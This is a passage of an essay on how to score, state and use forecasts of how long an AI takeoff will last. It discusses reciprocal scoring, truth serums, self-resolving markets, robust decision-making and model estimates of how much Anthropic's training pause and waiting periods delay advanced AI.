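Davidson's personal forecast, for example, gives a 25% chance to a takeoff of under one year, 25% to one to three years, 30% to three to ten, and 20% to anything longer. The table compares its logarithmic scores with those of a forecast that gives each range 25%, and of an invented, confident forecast that gives the four ranges 5%, 80%, 10% and 5%.

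| Actual duration | Davidson | Equal chances | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −1.39 | −1.39 | −3.00 |
| 1 to 3 years | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.22 |
| 3 to 10 years | −1.20 | −1.39 | −2.30 |
| Over 10 years | −1.61 | −1.39 | −3.00 |

Whatever happens, Davidson's score will be within about 0.2 of the score for giving each of the four ranges an equal chance. A forecaster who is very uncertain should say so, so this is not a flaw in the forecast. But the outcome will barely show whether his modelling improved on an even split, though choosing the ranges for that split also takes some judgement.

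### Scoring a takeoff while it lasts

Once takeoff has begun by an agreed definition, we can partly score forecasts of its length before it ends. Suppose a year passes and takeoff is not complete. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance that it would last under a year gave a 40% chance to what happened, for a log score of ln 0.4, or −0.92. Another who gave a 10% chance to under a year scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. The second forecaster gave what happened 2.25 times the probability that the first did.

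At the end of each later year, the scorekeeper can apply the same rule to the forecast probability that takeoff would last through that year, given that it had lasted until the year began.

| | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeoff ends in year 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that it ends in year 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that it ends later | 20% | 75% |
| Score for year 1, without completion | −0.92 | −0.11 |
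| Score for year 2, if takeoff then ends | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| Total | −1.61 | −1.90 |

The instalments add up to ln 0.20 and ln 0.15, the ordinary logarithmic scores that the forecasters would have received for their original probabilities if everyone had waited for the outcome.

Interim scores can also mislead, because a forecaster who expects a slow takeoff can lead after one year and lose after two. While takeoff continues, the only evidence about its duration is that it hasn't ended yet, which always favours whoever expected it to last longest. A forecaster who says it will never end keeps a perfect score of zero until it ends. Scoring forecasts this way also requires agreement on when takeoff began.

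### Scoring predictions along the way

A takeoff model usually predicts things we can observe much sooner, such as chip spending or benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters who do well can be given more weight on longer-term questions. The AI Futures Project did something similar for a scenario when it graded *AI 2027*.

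Checking an early prediction helps us choose between two models only if their predictions differ. People who predict the near future well also may not have better judgement about the distant future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on that. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. They worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did on those.

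Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

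The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on these four AI questions but worse on climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

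The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore couldn't have used the accuracy scores to decide whether to believe the more worried participants or the less worried ones.

This is weaker evidence about takeoff than about risk, because the long-run questions were about catastrophes, not the time between two levels of AI. The test may also have been poor at detecting skill, since individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. If luck explains most of the differences in short-run scores, those scores won't correlate with anything. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

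Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. People who argued strongly that AI is dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the risk of embarrassment was lower. But someone who expects AI progress to accelerate late could sincerely make the same forecasts, because the early years would look ordinary.

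### Running a model from an earlier date

Modellers can also start a model in the past, enter only what people knew then, and compare the results with what followed. With Davidson's 2023 model, for example, they could enter the chip prices, budgets and algorithmic trends of 2012 and compare the predicted size of the largest training run in 2022 with its actual size.

Hindsight is hard to exclude when a forecasting method is tested on past events. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past questions to AI forecasters, with one prompt telling them to treat the forecast date as today and not to use any memory of how the event turned out. A person, or a language model trained on later text, may still use that memory. Similarly, a modeller in 2023 knew that larger training runs had produced much better AI and built a model around that fact, so entering figures from 2012 doesn't remove the hindsight from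 the equations.

Modellers who try many versions of a model may also find one that matches the past only by luck. If each of 20 worthless versions has an independent 5% chance of matching, the chance that at least one will match is 64%. Modellers can guard against this by choosing the final version before they look at the test period and by publishing every version they tried.

Even a fair success in forecasting would cover only years when AI contributed little to its own development. It would support the parts of Davidson's model that describe chips and budgets but would hardly test the equations for AI's help with research, which cut his estimate of takeoff's length from about 12 years to about 5.

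### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward careful work on questions that nobody can settle in time. Forecasters with good records are divided into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer they get. Someone who trusts the other team to research the question well, and to have the same information, should expect its median to be near the truth, so the best way to predict that median is to work out the answer.

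An obvious weakness of the method is that it can reward careless answers as well as careful ones. Suppose three people have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They would win the same prize by all saying zero without doing any work, all saying 100 million after a quick search, or all saying 500 million after serious modelling. Karger and colleagues argue that only careful answers win if everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer and knows that at least one participant always does the work.

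They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale.

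| Basis of the prize | Error in central estimates | Error over the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring therefore worked almost as well as scoring against outcomes, though it did slightly but statistically significantly worse on the second measure. But as Lehmann points out, these participants had to predict a separate panel with a reputation for accuracy, not a team like their own. The superforecasters on that panel competed on actual outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two teams have only each other to predict.

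A second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of these rankings fitted later research. But both teams, though careful and working separately, greatly underestimated the death toll. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

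### When everyone makes the same mistake

A takeoff forecast could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the effective compute gap is really 8 orders of magnitude and developers cross one a year, so takeoff will last eight years. Everyone on both teams relies on a published estimate of 4 orders of magnitude and expects four years. Then one forecaster finds a mistake in the estimate and correctly concludes that takeoff will last eight years. If the penalty is the squared difference in years, she has these choices.

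| Her forecast | Penalty against the other team's median (4 years) | Penalty against the truth (8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 | 16 |
| 5 years | 1 | 9 |
| 8 years | 16 | 0 |

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters by how closely they match another team's median. If only one forecaster notices a mistake that everyone else has made, she gets the worst score for reporting her corrected forecast, while the others get perfect scores. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the other team has also found the mistake and moved its median to eight years, she minimises her expected penalty by forecasting five years. She doesn't believe that number, and it hides most of what she has learned.

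Karger and colleagues recognise that the method can discourage people from using private information, and recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding something, the chance that nobody does is only 0.5%. That calculation helps less with a shared error, because people don't search independently if they all treat the same report as settled. Anyone who did find something would still have to persuade at least 25 of the other 49 to move the median.

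Predicting other forecasters' answers is a separate skill from predicting events. In the 2022 tournament, the people most convinced that AI is dangerous overestimated how much risk others would see. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised them for this, whether or not they were right about AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using such measures to supplement accuracy scores, which is safer than using them alone.

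### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Other methods try to reward honesty even in people whose opinions are unusual. One is peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and then sees a different piece of imperfect evidence.

Suppose everyone starts by giving a fast takeoff a 50% chance, and each person then sees evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Someone whose evidence points to "fast" should think there is a 68% chance that another person's does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Someone whose evidence points to "slow" should put that chance at 32%. The organiser asks each person only which way their evidence points, works out the corresponding prediction, and scores it against another person's answer using a logarithmic rule.

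If everyone else is honest, a person with "fast" evidence scores −0.63 on average for saying "fast" and −0.90 for lying. But if everyone says "fast" regardless of their evidence, each person scores −0.39, which is better than honesty. In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers who played a simple version many times soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and honesty took no effort, so harder forecasting questions might give a different result.

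In peer prediction, the organiser has to know what everyone believed at the start. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement. Each person states what they believe and predicts how others will answer, then earns a reward if their own answer is more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents choose "under three years" but the typical prediction was 20%, each person who chose it earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for that answer. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they can expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

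The serum needs many respondents, and here too they can collude. Most experiments also tested something simpler than the serum, because the researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward but didn't explain how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when no money was at stake, but those who had to pay gave 44%. People who heard the claim about honesty said 47%.

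The best evidence for the serum itself comes from an experiment that left out the claim. Respondents said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and saw their scores change as they answered. Over time, they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

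In takeoff forecasts, dishonesty may also be a smaller problem than sincere error. A truth serum could help with a researcher who might exaggerate to attract attention or hedge to avoid embarrassment, but it can't correct a bad estimate of the gap that the researcher sincerely believes.

### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market on takeoff would normally have to wait for takeoff to end before it could settle. *Save 2050* (2026) explains why prices before then are a poor substitute for the outcome. The price of a futures contract has to meet the market price of the goods when the contract expires, but nothing similar constrains the price of a prediction about 2050 in the meantime, so noise and sentiment may dominate it.

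Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that uses a well-informed participant as the anchor. People state a probability one at a time, after seeing all earlier answers. After each answer, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last person's forecast then stands in for the truth, and the others earn money according to how much closer to it they moved the forecast. Suppose one person raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and the last person says 60%. The first person's score is

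0.6 × ln(0.50/0.30) + 0.4 × ln(0.50/0.70) = 0.17.

The last few people receive a flat fee, so that nobody's reward depends on someone who answered just after them. Otherwise, a participant could gain by misleading the next person. One false answer has little effect on the final forecast if enough new information arrives between the two. Someone who copies the existing forecast scores zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption is the least plausible for takeoff, because many forecasters have read the same few reports. Suppose ten people read the same report, which favours a fast takeoff by 2 to 1, and each counts it as new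 evidence. Together they would push the probability from 50% to 99.9%, although the report justifies only 67%. The market rewards the other nine for this mistake if the last person makes it too.

There is little experimental evidence on such markets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compared ordinary markets with a simpler kind that settles at its own price at a time unknown to traders. The danger is that traders will bet on what others will bet, as in a contest the economist John Maynard Keynes likened to the stock market, where judges guess which faces other judges will find prettiest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams expected traders to take the question at face value instead, because its content is the one thing they can all see. Trading looked similar in the two kinds of market, but the experiment had only six participants, too few for statistical conclusions.

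### Checking a forecast against itself

Some forecasting mistakes can be found without an outcome or another forecast to compare against. Suppose someone gives a software intelligence explosion a 30% chance, and thinks takeoff has a 70% chance of lasting under a year if the explosion happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance of a takeoff under a year should be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%. If they say 50%, at least one of their numbers has to change, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

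Passing this check is easy. A forecaster who is certain that takeoff will last exactly 400 years is perfectly coherent.

Sensitivity checks, such as Davidson's tests of each input in his model, show which assumptions most affect the result. If changing one input moves the duration from one year to nine, a narrow forecast needs strong evidence about that input. But a stable result can still be wrong, because modellers can only vary the assumptions they have noticed, and every version of a model may leave out the same obstacle.

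### Truth, honesty and agreement

| Method | What it compares the forecast with | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Survival scoring | The takeoff so far | Truth, but in favour of long forecasts until takeoff ends |
| Intermediate predictions | Events before or during takeoff | Truth of related claims |
| Running a model from an earlier date | Past events | Truth about the past, if modellers exclude hindsight |
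| Peer prediction, truth serum, self-resolving markets | Other people's answers | Honesty, if the assumptions hold; otherwise agreement |
| Reciprocal scoring | Another team's median | Agreement |
| Coherence and sensitivity checks | The forecast's own numbers and assumptions | Consistency and dependence on assumptions |

The forecaster who found the mistake in the published gap would score badly on every method that compares her with her peers. If she also predicted that AI would still fail at particular tasks two years into takeoff, and her colleagues predicted that it would have mastered them, evidence for her forecast could start to appear six years before takeoff ended.

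## Stating and using a forecast that cannot yet be tested

"Takeoff will be fast" could mean six months from AGI to superintelligence, or four years from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. An official who has to prepare for takeoff needs to know which. It will be years before an outcome can reveal a misunderstanding, so the forecaster has to include everything a user needs in the forecast.

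### What a usable statement contains

The table rewrites the vague claim in a form that people can use and later check. The numbers are invented.

| Part | "Takeoff will be fast", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Start | The first AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff |
| End | The first AI that exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |
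| Conditions | Governments and companies deliberately delay AI by no more than three months in total, and no war cuts off the supply of chips |
| Distribution | 10% under 4 months, 30% under 1 year, 50% under 2 years, 75% under 5 years, 90% under 15 years. The remaining 10% includes a 3% chance that AI never reaches the end point |
| Judgement | A model gave 20% for under a year. The forecaster raised this to 30% because the model leaves out AI's help in designing chips |
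| What would change it | Three doublings of software efficiency, each quicker than the last with no extra chips, would raise the chance of under a year to 50%. Three that got slower would lower it to 10% |

The end points of a takeoff forecast should suit the decision it informs. Davidson notes that his 2023 model can predict when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception. An official who worries mainly about manipulation would need a further argument connecting AI's economic output to those abilities.

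A forecast's conditions should be specific enough for people to check whether they hold. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed full-speed progress, which Lifland and colleagues described in their November update as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three weeks later Anthropic announced that it was delaying a training run by six weeks, and readers had to guess whether that was substantial. A forecaster should also say how likely the conditions are to hold. If there is a 50% chance that governments will step in, a 30% chance of a takeoff under a year at full speed adds only 15 percentage points to the overall chance of a takeoff that short.

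Davidson published his model's percentiles and his own in separate tables, which makes the role of judgement easy to see. He said he adjusted the model's results by eye, and called his own probabilities "still massively in flux".

Such a comparison can still understate how much a forecast depends on judgement. Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, which he explicitly raised to 60% using his own judgement. But the 43% also depends on judgement, since the AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A forecaster can show how much those guesses matter by rerunning the model with other defensible values.

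When forecasters record their adjustments, other people can check those adjustments later. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he expected unknown mistakes in the model to make its dates too early. That December he thought the later date looked more accurate, and he cited this when he moved his next forecast later too. By November 2026 he and his colleagues expected an AI that replaces all human AI researchers, a more advanced milestone, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, his 2025 adjustment made his forecast less accurate.

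Some adjustments give a critic little to examine. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He mentioned some specific omissions, but the reason he gave for the cut was that the model's figure "feels too confident". Disclosing such an adjustment is still better than changing the number without telling anyone.

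Naming observations in advance makes it harder to explain away a surprise. In August 2026, even the most aggressive inputs to Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied a speed-up of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had been wrong and began looking for the reason. They also kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that replaces all human researchers. Filtering simulations is a quick way to revise a forecast, but it doesn't correct any errors in the model's equations.

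A forecaster can check these planned revisions for consistency, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. In the rewritten claim, suppose there is a 40% chance that doublings will get quicker, a 40% chance that they will get slower, and a 20% chance of a mixed result that leaves the forecast unchanged. The average is 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 30%, which matches the current forecast. If the average were 40%, the forecaster should already forecast 40%.

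### Two plans and three durations

Suppose a government has to choose between two plans as takeoff begins. It can build a large inspection agency, which will do little in its first year but a great deal after that, or it can give a small team of existing regulators emergency powers now. The table scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how much of the danger from AI it would remove. The scores are invented, but the probabilities are Davidson's.

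| | Under 1 year (25%) | 1 to 10 years (55%) | Over 10 years (20%) | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agency | 0 | 70 | 100 | 58.5 | 0 |
| Small team | 40 | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 40 |

The expected score is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. The agency's is clearly higher. But the agency has a one-in-four chance of achieving nothing, and a government that faces only one takeoff can't make up the loss in a later one.

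To use expected value, the government also needs probabilities it can trust. Davidson gave a second set of probabilities for people who think AGI requires much less computation than he estimates. They are 40% for a takeoff of under a year, 50% for one to ten years, and 10% for anything longer. With these probabilities, the agency's expected score falls to 45 and the small team's to 46, so the small team becomes the better plan.

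One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the government considers anything from 25% to 40% reasonable for a takeoff under a year, neither plan is better across the whole range, but the government still has to choose. It can work out the probability at which the better plan changes. If the two longer durations keep the same relative chances as in the table, the small team becomes the better choice once the chance of a takeoff under a year passes 41%. The government's advisers then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 41%.

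Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for such cases, including long-term planning of water supplies. They start with a plan rather than a forecast, test it in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then try to improve it. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best in the most likely future.

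If "tolerable" means a score of at least 35, only the small team passes in all three columns. Robustness can also be judged by regret, the gap between a plan's score and the best available score in the same column. A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible would choose the agency, whose largest regret is 40, in a short takeoff, over the small team, whose largest is 50, in a long one. A government that wants a robust plan therefore still has to decide which failures it minds most.

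The method is most useful when it leads to a better plan. The government might give the small team its powers now and spend the rest of the money on a slightly smaller agency. If this combination scored 35, 60 and 80, its expected score would be 57.75 with Davidson's main probabilities, almost as high as the large agency's. With his alternative probabilities it would be 52, higher than either original plan. The combination also passes the tolerability test. A planner who considered only the median duration of three years would have had no reason to look for it, because the large agency scores highest in the column for that duration.

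### Planning for events in a world like today's

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", a way to plan without assigning a probability to each duration. The planner assumes that key events, such as the development of transformative AI, happen in a world otherwise much like the present one, and asks what people should do. His main example was an imaginary company that could soon build transformative AI. It had between six months and two years to make the technology safer before a competitor was likely to deploy its own.

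Nearcasting makes plans concrete because the planner has to work with existing institutions, laws and techniques. It also focuses on early arrival, which would leave people the least time to correct a bad plan. But the planner still has to assume some duration, as Karnofsky did for the company's lead. The plan may fit badly if takeoff lasts fifteen years and governments, companies and AI change greatly. Revising it would still be easier than inventing an emergency plan during a six-month takeoff.

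*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) comes close to this approach. Jurkovic gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. He argues that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety should switch to plans that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. He suggests persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement, lobbying California's state government, and lobbying the federal government if a much more serious AI incident happens first.

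This advice is good if a short takeoff is likely, or if work done now makes little difference in a long one. Otherwise it could do harm, because a field that drops every project longer than a year will have accomplished little by year five.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for a plan that doesn't depend on how long takeoff lasts. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, slowing to 50 km/h would still be too dangerous, so the driver should stop, which is safe however far away the edge is.

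The comparison is weaker when several cars are racing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. The careful company would then make matters worse by stopping alone. This objection doesn't apply to an agreement under which every company stops. Unlike Häggström's argument, it also relies on two probabilities that nobody can test.

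### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining shows how people use such forecasts in practice. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

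Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead over its competitors, while the world reaches dangerous AI at almost the same time as it would have without the delay. Anthropic is delaying one training run but not the research that goes into it, so the run can start in January with better algorithms than it would have had in November.

Forecasters have used the group's model to estimate the effect of another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for legislation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

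| Length of wait | Delay to AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Delay to AI that at least equals top experts at virtually everything | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A waiting period has more effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström supposes that reaching a critical level of AI might take six more generations of Claude. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add 84 days, over twice the 37 days in the simulation. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two, which is much longer than the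 delay from any of these measures.

The waiting period also affects the length of takeoff, because it delays later milestones more than earlier ones. With a 60- to 90-day wait, the time between the two milestones in Lifland's estimates grows by very roughly one and a half to three months. This figure comes from subtracting one median from another, so it is only a guide. The six-week delay comes before takeoff as the group defines it. If it moves the start and the end by the same two or three days, the length of takeoff does not change.

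Nobody will ever see the history in which Anthropic started training in November, so nobody can measure the delay's effect by comparing two dates. The estimate describes the decision's effect within a model. One way to calculate it is to simulate each possible future twice, with and without the delay, and subtract. Dangerous AI might arrive on 10 March 2028 in one version and 13 March in the other. In another future, the dates might be 4 June and 6 June 2031. Arrival differs by more than three years between the two futures, but the delay changes it by only three days in the first and two in the second. An estimate of the delay's effect can therefore be much more certain than either date, because most errors affect both versions equally and cancel out.

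Errors in estimating the delay itself do not cancel out. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. If so, the true delay might be zero. The delay could also be longer than estimated if other companies followed Anthropic's example, or if the company's best researchers moved to safety work and stayed there.

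Evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could investigate some of this. They could compare its earlier training schedule with what it did, see how it used the chips that the delayed run would have occupied, and measure whether research slowed between November and January. This evidence would test the assumptions behind the estimate of two to three days, but not the estimate directly.

The estimate also leaves out the safety work that the delay was meant to allow. Six weeks of better security work could be worth having even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

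### Whether a number claims too much

Critics can reasonably object that numbers like these make guesses look like measurements. A reader who sees "two to three days" may assume that someone measured it. People who repeat such a number rarely include its qualifications. Davidson warned that his probabilities were in flux, but others can copy the table next to that warning, which starts at 0.1 years, and leave the warning out. Later forecasters may also stay close to a published number only because it came first.

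The usual reply is that decisions depend on an estimate whether or not anyone states it. A government that chooses the large agency in the example is acting as if the chance of a takeoff under a year were below 41%. If its officials never discuss that chance, they avoid false precision, but their choice still assumes the chance is below 41%, and nobody can question that assumption. The AI Futures Project defends its model on similar grounds, saying that a model makes reasoning explicit, so readers can see which arguments matter most to the forecasters and replace any guess they disagree with.

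This reply justifies making an estimate, but not stating it more precisely than the evidence allows. The government in the example does not need to distinguish 25% from 27%, and an adviser who is confident only that the chance is below 41% can say that. Likewise, "probably less than a week" would have been almost as useful to policymakers as "two to three days", and they would have been less likely to mistake it for a measurement.
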